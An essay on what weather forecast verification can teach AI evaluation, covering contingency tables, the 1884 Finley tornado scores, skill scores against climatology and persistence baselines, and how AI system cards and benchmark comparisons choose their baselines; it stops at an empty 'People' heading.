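# What weather forecast verification can teach the evaluation of AI systems

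## What is forecast verification, and what in AI evaluation resembles a forecast?

Forecast verification measures how good a set of forecasts was by comparing them with the matching observations. Weather services do it routinely, and meteorologists have long argued about how to do it. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a note from the US weather agency NOAA, traces the arguments back to the first routine forecasts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats a dispute over tornado forecasts in 1884 as a landmark in the history of verification.

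AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and what harm they may cause. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that companies cite test results when they release a system, and that the same results appear in procurement guidelines and policy debates. People who use results this way want to know how the system will behave after the test, for people the testers never met. Used this way, a test result may resemble a forecast, which raises the question of whether anyone could verify it the way a weather service verifies its forecast of tomorrow's maximum temperature.

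### How a weather service checks itself

Verification starts by pairing each forecast with a later observation of the same quantity, at the place and time the forecast was for. Britain's national weather service, the Met Office (2026), does this at around 120 sites. It counts a temperature forecast as accurate if it is within 2°C of the observed value. In spring 2026, 95% of its forecasts of the daily maximum were accurate one day ahead, and 77% were accurate five days ahead. The figures for the daily minimum were lower, at 86% and 59%. The 2°C tolerance is a choice, and all these percentages would have been lower with a tolerance of 1°C.

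Some forecasts are a plain yes or no. For these a meteorologist sorts the pairs into a contingency table, which counts hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. The online guide *Forecast verification*, the work of an international group of meteorologists, illustrates the idea with an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
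| No rain forecast | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct rejections) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

It rained on 105 of the 365 days, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 29%. The hit rate (H) is the share of rainy days for which the forecaster predicted rain, which is 82/105, or 78%. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of dry days for which the forecaster predicted rain, which is 38/260, or 15%. F is easy to confuse with the share of rain forecasts that were wrong, which is 38/120, or 32%.

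Percentages like these mean little unless we know how hard the forecasts were to get right. Where the temperature hardly changes from day to day, anyone can predict it to within 2°C. Meteorologists therefore compare their forecasts with a baseline that takes no expertise to produce. One such baseline is climatology, the long-run average or frequency for the place and season. Another is persistence, which assumes the latest observed value will continue.

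Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, paired 590 forecasts of the day's high in Oklahoma City with what the thermometer then recorded. Persistence, which here meant repeating the previous day's high, missed by 6.62°F on average. The local National Weather Service office missed by 2.80°F. A skill score expresses the improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the improvement that a perfect forecast would make. A perfect forecast has zero error, so the office's skill was

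(6.62 − 2.80) / (6.62 − 0) = 0.58.

Measured skill depends a good deal on the baseline. The same office's skill drops to about 0.08 when the baseline is the average of two computer-based forecasts, which missed by 3.04°F.

Forecasters also give probabilities, which they often get from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or use different versions of a model. If 35 of 50 runs bring rain to Leeds tomorrow, the forecaster can read that as a 70% chance. One day's weather cannot show whether the 70% was right, but a meteorologist can check many 70% forecasts to see whether rain followed about seven times in ten. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) describes it as "a joint property of the forecast-observation pairs", so nobody can assess it from the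 forecasts alone.

### Good in one way, bad in another

People who call a forecast good may mean something other than that it matched the weather. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between the forecast and the observation. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people gain by using the forecast to make decisions.

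A forecast's quality can easily differ from its value. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value because nobody was in doubt. It also gives an opposite example, in which a computer model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong places. The forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, yet it might be very useful to a forecaster drafting a public bulletin for the region. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's point that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing what users decide.

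Consistency is hard to assess because outsiders can rarely see it. Brooks and Doswell did not try to assess it for Oklahoma City, since they had no access to what the forecasters privately thought. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance but announces only "rain" has been inconsistent, even if it then rains. Murphy called the widespread habit of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*.

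The same gap between private judgement and published wording could occur in an AI safety report. Suppose an evaluator privately puts the chance of some serious misuse at 10%, and the published report describes the risk as "low". A reader outside the company cannot tell what probability the evaluator had in mind, or whether someone softened the wording.

### What AI evaluators test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hard mathematics problems. The evaluator gives the system the problems, and a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) decides which answers are correct. The score is the share of correct answers. Even within mathematics, benchmarks differ in what they are meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe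 that MATH, an older benchmark, defines its target in terms of "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath defines its target in terms of AI's potential contributions to mathematical research.

Evaluators run a risk evaluation to learn how likely or how severe harm from a system is. One example is a test for regurgitation, in which a language model reproduces passages of its training data word for word or nearly so, raising privacy and copyright problems. The evaluators must decide how long a matching passage has to be to count, such as 30 or 50 tokens (roughly, word fragments). They must also decide whether to count whatever leaks in any use of the system or only what an adversary could extract efficiently. Wallach and colleagues stress that each of these decisions changes what the resulting number means. The leak rate under deliberate attack, for example, may be a poor guide to the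 leak rate in ordinary use.

### Four things that can pass for forecasts

Four things in AI evaluation are easy to confuse: a benchmark score, a probability that an AI system states, a yes-or-no flag from a monitoring program, and an evaluator's prediction of how a system will behave after release. A meteorologist would handle each differently.

A benchmark score is a measurement. If a system solves 60 of 100 test problems, the 60% is closer to a thermometer reading than to a forecast, because it records something that has already happened. It becomes part of a forecast when someone adds a claim about what comes next, such as "the system will correctly answer between 55% and 65% of the mathematics questions that customers submit in March." In April, anyone with the results can check that claim. Wallach and colleagues list this as a separate check on any measurement and call it predictive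 validity, meaning how well the measurements predict observable things outside the test that ought to be related to them.

A mathematics benchmark may imply a prediction, since nobody would build one without believing that it stood for something. But an unstated prediction has no event, date or margin, so no observation can count against it. People who take a score at face value are in effect making a persistence forecast, using yesterday's reading as tomorrow's value. The persistence forecasters in Oklahoma City used readings from the same city, whereas a benchmark score comes from a set of test problems and has to apply to whatever people ask in practice. Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people and AI systems interact.

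A probability that an AI system states is a forecast if it concerns something that will turn out true or false. *Foresight Arena* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores AI agents on such probabilities with a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when forecasters state the probability they believe. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports Brier scores for several models. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. In that experiment the base rate was 29.2%, so a model has to score below 0.292 × 0.708, or about 0.21, to do better than a program that answers 29.2% to every question.

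Stated probabilities also show how a forecast's quality and value can differ outside meteorology. *Foresight Arena* describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave six leading models real money to trade on prediction markets for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 30.8% of its money on the Kalshi exchange, while losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. This difference suggests that profit depended on much besides foresight, which is the reason for scoring the probabilities directly. An evaluator can use either trading returns or probability scores to learn how well an AI system predicts events in the world, but not whether the same system will leak private data.

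A monitor is a program, often a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), that scans an AI system's inputs or outputs and marks the ones that look harmful. Its flags usually concern the present. "This reply demeans a social group" is an estimate of something that is already the case, so it is not strictly a forecast. The same methods still apply, and *Forecast verification* recommends them for "estimates as well as forecasts". If people label a sample of replies and the evaluator treats their labels as the observations, each reply in the sample falls into one of the four cells of the rain table. The sample must include replies that the monitor passed. Reviewers who read only flagged replies can count the hits and false alarms but not the harmful replies that the monitor missed, and they need that count to calculate either H or F.

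In AI evaluation, what most resembles a weather forecast is an evaluator's prediction of how a system will behave after release. An example is "In the first three months, fewer than one reply in 100,000 will reproduce 50 or more tokens of training text." This prediction specifies an event, a population of cases, a period and a number, and monitoring could show it to be wrong. Predicting a rate makes sense here because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, a generative system can give different outputs for the same input. Checking the prediction requires access to the system's real conversations, which an outside evaluator may not have.

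Weidinger and colleagues also describe how a measurement can be sound while a prediction based on it fails. Pre-release tests might show that a system writes working code, and monitoring might then show that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. The unwritten prediction that failed was that working code would serve the people who asked for it. Weidinger and colleagues propose feeding such findings back into the tests, for instance by checking whether code is legible as well as whether it runs.

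### Many forecasts, each soon checked

That feedback loop is part of a broader call for a science of evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues draw its lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: metrics must apply to real-world performance, evaluators must keep refining them, and the work needs institutions with money and authority. The car industry first concentrated on drivers' errors. Attention turned to how well the car protected people in a crash only as accidents kept rising. In medicine, a US database of adverse events after vaccination helped researchers discover cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

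Weather forecasting adds to those examples a very large number of explicit forecasts, each of which can be checked against an observation within days. One forecast a day of the maximum temperature at each of the Met Office's 120 or so sites produces about 11,000 pairs of forecast and observation over the 92 days of spring. These pairs are not independent, since a single heatwave covers many sites at once, but the sample is still very large. An incident database, by contrast, collects harms that somebody noticed and reported. It does not pair each harm with an earlier prediction, and it leaves out the uneventful days, which a forecaster's record has to include.

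The short wait also protects against self-deception. Weather forecasting rarely uses formal pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results. But according to *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), traditional short-term forecasting often had the same safeguard built in, because developers froze a new model and then scored it in real time on measures the field had used for years. Questions in a published benchmark can leak into a model's training data, but tomorrow's temperature cannot, because it does not exist yet.

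AI developers release new models far less often than weather services issue forecasts, but people may have millions of conversations with a single popular model. A week of use could therefore provide plenty of observations for checking a prediction about how often the model repeats its training text. For a prediction that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe, there is only one observation to check, and it takes a long time to collect. The most likely outcome is that no catastrophe happens, which would fit a careful forecast and a careless one about equally well.

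## How do meteorologists separate skill from easy cases?

A forecast that nothing unusual will happen is usually right, and the forecaster deserves little credit for it. This problem was central to an 1884 dispute over tornado forecasts, which began when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a forecasting experiment. He reported a success rate above 95%. Within six months, three critics had proposed other ways of scoring the same forecasts. Most of their measures, now generally named after other people, are still used by weather services.

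### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884, Finley studied the weather maps twice a day and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A "favourable" forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed through the district in that time. Finley listed the results by month and district. Murphy sets them out as a single contingency table:

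| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct rejections) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The share of correct forecasts is (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%.

The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied two months later in the same journal. Anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a map, would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). Gilbert said that Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult even though tornadoes were so rare.

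By percentage correct, then, Finley did worse than someone who always forecast no tornado. Yet he clearly knew something about tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The critics wanted a measure that would reflect this knowledge without being dominated by the 2,680 easy cases.

### Subtracting the lucky hits

Gilbert first left out the correct rejections. Of the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, 28 were hits, a ratio of 0.228. Gilbert was not satisfied with this ratio because it still depends on how common the event is. In a wet climate, someone who forecasts rain at random will often be right.

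The next step was to estimate how many hits luck alone would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so a person who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random could expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the top and the bottom of the fraction and called the result the "ratio of success":

(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 0.216.

The ratio of success is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than chance and negative for worse ones. Forecasting "no tornado" every time scores exactly 0. Gilbert also checked what happens when "no tornado" is the event of interest. The first ratio rises from 0.228 to 0.966, while the ratio of success stays at 0.216, so swapping the labels can't improve it.

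In November 1884 the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route. Imagine that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts. Someone else makes the rest by calling "tornado" at random, with probability q. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and raises no false alarms, so the hit rate and false alarm rate of the mixture are

H = i + (1 − i)q

F = (1 − i)q.

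Subtracting the second line from the first gives i = H − F. For Finley's forecasts, this is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Finley's record matches that of a forecaster who knew the answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time.

It may seem odd that two sensible corrections for luck give 0.216 and 0.523 for the same table. Write a, b, c and d for the hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections, and n for their total. The two measures then have the same numerator:

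ratio of success = (ad − bc) / [(ad − bc) + n(b + c)]

H − F = (ad − bc) / [(a + c)(b + d)].

Gilbert's formula penalizes misses and false alarms equally. In Peirce's, H − F, each miss lowers H by 1/51 and each false alarm raises F by only 1/2,752, so one miss lowers the score as much as about 54 false alarms. If Finley had issued another 100 tornado forecasts, all of them wrong, Gilbert's ratio of success would have dropped by about half, to 0.111, but H − F would have fallen only to 0.487.

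The gap between Gilbert's measure and Peirce's narrows when the event is more common. For the invented year of rain forecasts, with a base rate of 29%, *Forecast verification* gives 0.44 for Gilbert's measure and 0.63 for Peirce's. Both formulas are valid, but they penalize false alarms differently, and the right penalty depends on what people do when they hear the warning.

### One number or several

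M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, offered a third measure a few weeks after Peirce. It multiplies H − F by the difference between the share of tornado forecasts that a tornado followed and the share of no-tornado forecasts that a tornado followed. For Finley this is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142. Doolittle then calculated that skill accounted for 92% of Finley's success with tornado forecasts and only 15% of his success with no-tornado forecasts.

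In 1888 Doolittle also applied a correction for chance to the percentage correct itself. Random forecasts in Finley's proportions, 100 "tornado" to 2,703 "no tornado", would be right about 2,655.64 times. The corrected figure is

(2,708 − 2,655.64) / (2,803 − 2,655.64) = 0.355.

Doolittle had no faith in this number. The original percentages mixed unlike classes of prediction, and Doolittle thought that removing the chance successes "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Meteorologists adopted the number anyway after Heidke proposed it independently in 1926.

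| Measure | Value for Finley | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's first ratio | 0.228 | Threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score |
| Peirce's H − F | 0.523 | Peirce's skill score, true skill statistic |
| Doolittle's corrected percentage | 0.355 | Heidke skill score, Cohen's kappa |

All these measures are for forecasts with two classes. For three or more, Doolittle wrote, "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution". The difficulty is that more classes allow more kinds of error. With two classes, a forecaster can make only two kinds, a miss or a false alarm, and a score only has to set how much one counts relative to the other. With three classes there are six kinds of error, and with six classes there are thirty.

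H. H. Clayton faced this problem with forecasts from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, which sorted the weather of early 1889 into six classes from fair to snow. The forecast was "fair" six times when the sky turned out cloudy and five times when it snowed. Most people would mind the second mistake more, but the counts don't show how much more.

The problem remains when each class of weather is scored separately. Gilbert's ratio of success is 0.37 for Clayton's fair-weather forecasts and 0.17 for his snow forecasts, so an average of the two depends on the weight given to snow. Clayton eventually decided to weight each kind of weather by its importance, "even though the weighting be somewhat arbitrary". Murphy writes that arbitrary weights and simplifying assumptions remain after more than a century of later proposals, and concludes that no universally acceptable measure exists.

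The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that one number was enough to evaluate forecasts, even those with only two classes, and preferred to tabulate what weather followed each forecast. For the summer of 1883 in Hamburg, cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of warmth and 54% of the month-ahead forecasts of cold, so those forecasts contained almost no information. For the daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%, so one can see without a score that the daily forecasts were far more informative.

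### Which baseline?

Gilbert's ratio and Doolittle's corrected percentage both subtract what chance would achieve from the top and the bottom of a fraction. The skill score for Oklahoma City had the same form, with persistence in place of chance. For any baseline, the formula is

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score).

The American Meteorological Society's glossary lists chance as a possible baseline, along with climatology and persistence. A harder baseline only reduced the skill in Oklahoma City, but it changes Finley's from positive to negative. His skill over chance is 0.355 when measured by the number of correct forecasts. Finley was correct 2,708 times out of 2,803, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 2,752 times, so his skill against that baseline is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86.

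Chance is often too easy a baseline to beat, and *Forecast verification* suggests that climatology or persistence is likely to be a better one. Clayton had a different objection to Gilbert's calculation, which uses the number of tornadoes that occurred in the season being tested. Nobody knew that number beforehand, so Clayton wanted to use the frequency from earlier years. Murphy agrees that using the season's own frequency understates skill, because the forecaster gets no credit for recognising that the season would be unusual.

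For quantities such as temperature, a little algebra shows whether climatology or persistence is harder to beat. Suppose the temperature varies around a constant mean μ with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between today's value, x, and the later value, y. Climatology always forecasts μ. Its mean squared error is the average of (y − μ)², which is σ² by definition. Persistence forecasts x, so its mean squared error is the average of (y − x)². Writing x and y as departures from μ and expanding the square gives

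σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

This is smaller than σ² when ρ is greater than 0.5. Above that value, persistence is the harder baseline, and below it climatology is.

Take a place where σ² = 16, so that the temperature typically strays 4°C from its mean, and where ρ = 0.8 from one day to the next. Climatology's mean squared error is 16 and persistence's is 2 × 16 × 0.2 = 6.4. If the local forecaster's is 4, the two skill scores are

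over climatology: (4 − 16) / (0 − 16) = 0.75

over persistence: (4 − 6.4) / (0 − 6.4) = 0.375.

A weather service could truthfully publish either number. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) reports general agreement that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method, so here the service should publish 0.375.

*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) describes a baseline that is harder to beat than climatology or persistence. It blends the two as ρx + (1 − ρ)μ, which starts from today's value and moves it part of the way back towards the average. The blend's mean squared error is σ²(1 − ρ²), or 5.76 in the example, and the forecaster's skill over it is 0.31. The blend improves most on the better of the two when ρ = 0.5, where climatology and persistence have the same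 mean squared error and the blend's is a quarter lower.

Meteorologists had known about the blend of climatology and persistence for some 30 years when Murphy wrote about it in 1992, but few used it as a baseline. It would have lowered the published skill of many routine forecasts, which may be partly why. Researchers forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, did take it up. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a baseline from climatology, persistence and the recent trend, deliberately leaving out physics. Landsea and Knaff (2000) then used it to judge predictions of the 1997–98 El Niño, and described beating it as "a more difficult task" than beating persistence.

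### How the harder baseline changes with lead time

Today's temperature is a good guide to tomorrow's and a poor guide to the temperature in ten days' time. As the lead time grows, ρ falls and the error of persistence rises, while climatology's error stays where it was. If the correlation in the example shrinks by the same factor of 0.8 each day, the mean squared errors are:

| Days ahead | ρ | Persistence | Climatology | Blend |
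|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 16 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 11.5 | 16 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 15.6 | 16 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 18.9 | 16 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 28.6 | 16 | 15.8 |

Climatology becomes more accurate than persistence between the third and fourth days of a forecast. A service that used only one of them would have a weak baseline for some of its forecasts, either persistence at ten days or climatology at one. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) avoids this by counting a forecast as usefully skilful only if its error is lower than that of both baselines.

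The error of persistence stops growing once ρ reaches zero. The mean squared error is then 2σ², so the typical error is √2 times that of climatology, or 41% higher. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) points out in a user guide that forecasts from a realistic computer model reach the same limit. Far enough ahead, the model still produces plausible storms and calm spells, but they no longer match the real ones, and forecasting them wrongly produces a larger error than forecasting the average. The algebra is the same as for persistence, except that ρ is now the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from climatology, which is why the guide gives 50% as the correlation at which a model's error equals climatology's.

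The lead time at which climatology overtakes persistence also depends on how climatology is defined. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) compared simple forecasts of geopotential, a measure of the height at which air pressure falls to a given level. For the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up, persistence had a typical error of 936 m²/s² three days ahead. It beat a single average for the whole year, which had an error of 1,075, but lost to an average for the week of the year, which had an error of 816. The annual average is easy to beat in January and July because it ignores the seasons. The weekly average overtook persistence between one and two days ahead.

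People who rely on persistence do not always check whether a seasonal average would be a better guess. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026) describes a system for forecasting bleaching in *Pyropia*, an edible seaweed. The system needed recent measurements of dissolved nitrogen in the sea. Where there were none, it reused the last one, in one case using a May value in October, 132 days later. The developers eventually compared carrying values forward with using seasonal averages, on 22,736 pairs of consecutive measurements from 425 stations. The seasonal averages did better at every gap length. For gaps of 105 to 135 days, they cut the average error from 86.0 micrograms per litre, which was more than the median nitrogen level, to 57.3.

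### What a skill score hides

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that the perfect score in the skill formula is often unattainable, so it is usually wrong to read a skill of 0.75 as three-quarters of the way to the best possible forecast. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting point grow. Suppose the lowest mean squared error achievable with the available measurements in the temperature example were 3 rather than 0. The forecaster with an error of 4 would then have made 12 of the 13 possible units of improvement over climatology, or 92%. In practice, forecasters don't know the lowest achievable error, so they can't calculate this more useful fraction.

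Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two forecasting systems whose errors follow the same bell curve, so neither has any true skill over the other. Over N forecasts, the expected skill score based on mean squared error is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.02 for 100 forecasts but −0.25 for ten. The bias comes from dividing by the baseline's error. If the baseline does unusually well by chance, its error is tiny and the score can fall far below zero, but however badly it does, the score can't rise above 1. A short trial therefore tends to make a new system look worse than an equally good old one. Subtracting one system's mean squared error from the other's avoids this bias.

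The skill fraction can be hard to interpret when it is calculated from squared errors. If a forecaster cuts the average miss from 4°C to 3°C, a skill of 0.25 simply means that the misses are a quarter smaller. But when the typical error falls from 4°C to 2°C, as in the temperature example, the same forecasts have a skill over climatology of 0.75 in mean squared error and only 0.5 in its square root.

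Wheatcroft finds that skill scores lose even more meaning for probability forecasts. One way to score such a forecast, in bits, is to take −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If a forecaster gave the outcome a probability of 1/4 and the baseline gave it 1/8, the forecaster scores 2 bits and the baseline 3. If a second forecaster gave the outcome 1/16 and the baseline gave it 1/64, the scores are 4 and 6. Both forecasters score one-third lower than the baseline, so both have a skill of one-third, but the first doubled the baseline's probability and the second quadrupled it. Subtracting the forecaster's score from the baseline's gives 1 bit and 2 bits, which preserves that difference.

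Skill can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. Suppose the weather in the temperature example becomes more settled and ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while the forecaster's mean squared error stays at 4. Persistence's error falls to 3.2, so the forecaster's skill over persistence drops from 0.375 to −0.25. A reader could easily mistake that drop for a decline in the forecaster's work.

Wheatcroft advises reporting raw scores and the differences between them, in meaningful units. But a raw error alone doesn't show how hard the weather was to predict. Publishing the raw scores of both the forecaster and the baseline keeps those units and lets readers account for difficulty by calculating the skill score. The skill score alone would not let them recover the raw scores.

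## Which baselines do AI evaluations report, and which do they lack?

Meteorologists scored AI systems against climatology as early as 1989. *SHOOTOUT-89, A Comparative Evaluation of Knowledge-based Systems that Forecast Severe Weather* (Moninger, Flueck and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest that a NOAA laboratory in Colorado ran that summer between programs that forecast severe storms. Some programs applied rules from experienced forecasters. Another looked for similar days in past records, and one added up six weighted measurements.

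Each weekday the programs gave probabilities of significant and severe weather for that afternoon and evening. A full-time coordinator then phoned weather spotters, police and fire stations to find out what had happened. The baseline forecast gave the summer base rate every day. After 32 days, two of the six programs had beaten it, by up to 36% on the Brier score, while the worst was 50% worse than the baseline.

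Suppose the base rate was 30%. The baseline's Brier score would then be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the best system's about 0.13 and the worst system's about 0.32. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the worst system's score would be. Moninger and colleagues did not compare the systems with the official forecasts, partly because reliable storm reports were hard to get. The contest could therefore show which systems had skill, but not whether a forecast office would gain by using one.

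A system that writes code or answers exam questions has no climatology, so its evaluators have to find a substitute.

### Guesses and averages

The easiest baseline to beat is a random guess. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a system that scores 40% has made a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Beating this baseline shows that the system used some information in the questions. When the task is to repair software, a random answer is almost never right, so the baseline is effectively zero and the skill score is just the raw score.

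A baseline that always gives the most common answer is harder to beat when that answer is correct much more often than the others, as "no tornado" was for Finley's forecasts. If 2% of the replies used to test a monitor are harmful, a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

The average score of other models is perhaps the baseline closest to climatology. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 for that model on an index of intelligence, against a median of 40 for comparable models. But a developer's most expensive new model ought to score well above the median, so the median is too easy a baseline for it, just as the all-year average temperature is too easy a baseline for a January forecast.

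### The previous model

Developers often compare a new model with an older one, which amounts to using persistence as the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is an example. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only vetted users can get it. Anthropic's headline table sets the new model beside Fable 5, another of its models called Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are some of the scores for the Claude models, in per cent:

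| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 55.8 | 42.0 | 52.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 52.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 81.2 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (the same with images) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 |

The new model's measured improvement depends on which older model is the baseline. It beats Fable 5 in 12 of the full table's 14 rows, but beats both older Claude models in only nine. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its skill score is (55.8 − 42.0)/(100 − 42.0) = 0.24 with Fable 5 as the baseline and 0.07 with Opus 5. Meteorologists would choose Opus 5 because they favour the most accurate baseline available.

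The headline table has no uncertainty ranges, though Anthropic gives some standard errors elsewhere in the card. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they are 1.6 to 2 points per model. If the errors are independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 could then easily be luck, but the 13.8-point lead over Fable 5 is too large for that. All the models attempted the same 66 tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably reduce the uncertainty in these differences.

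The scores in such comparisons often come from different setups. Anthropic took GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal-Bench score of 37.3% from a public leaderboard. For that score, the model ran inside OpenAI's coding program, while the Claude models ran inside Anthropic's. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites evidence that changing the software around a model can shift its score by more than five points.

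The comparison also depends on how much computing each model uses. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1's best score was 63.6%, at medium effort, and Fable 5's was 64.9%, at a much higher effort. But when both ran at medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher and cost about half as much per task. A buyer with a fixed budget would want the comparison at medium effort.

Baselines also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) described OpenAI's next model on 4 September, three days after Anthropic published its card. Astra beat Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of OpenAI's own benchmark comparisons. For safety, OpenAI compared Astra with its own GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card. Without such reruns, the next model's scores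 would have no comparable baseline.

### The trend

When scores keep rising, a new model can beat the last one and still only match the trend. A harder baseline to beat is a forecast that scores will keep rising at the same rate. Evaluators can make this forecast with the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year.

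Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, based on internal results. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so applying the public rate of 14 points a year gives only a rough check. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is fixed at 130, which puts the projection for September 2026 at about 161. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% range of 158.2 to 169.0. This is an easy test of the trend, because Epoch AI estimated the rate from much of the same period.

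A stricter test starts from Mythos 5, which scored 159.5 and came out about 12 weeks before Mythos 5.1. Over that time, the trend predicts a gain of 3.2 points, to 162.7, and persistence predicts no gain. The actual gain was 2.5 points. Both predictions lie inside the range for Mythos 5.1, so this release alone is weak evidence for either. Over a full year, the two predictions would differ by 14 points, which is more than the width of the range.

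A trend line becomes too easy to beat if nobody updates it. Anthropic fitted its line to the best models before Claude Mythos Preview, which brought an unusually large jump in capability in April 2026. Later Mythos models have stayed above the line by a similar margin, and Anthropic concluded that the jump had raised the trend without making it steeper. Another score above the old line is therefore little evidence that progress is still speeding up, just as another month above the 1961–1990 average is little evidence that warming has accelerated.

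Evaluators also use the trend more loosely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the results alone could not rule out an advance well above the trend. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported METR's judgment.

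For Mythos 5.1, METR reported signs of an above-trend increase in some skills useful for AI research. The evidence came from a contest to train a small language model under tight constraints, but METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 specifically for such tasks. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with verifiable results. To turn such judgments into skill scores, an evaluator would need to state the score expected from the trend.

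On a single benchmark scored in percentages, a straight-line forecast eventually exceeds 100%. Fable 5 had already scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which left its successor almost no room to improve. Zeng and Papailiopoulos deal with this by converting each score s to log(s/(100 − s)) before making predictions. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as a rise from 90% to about 93%.

### People

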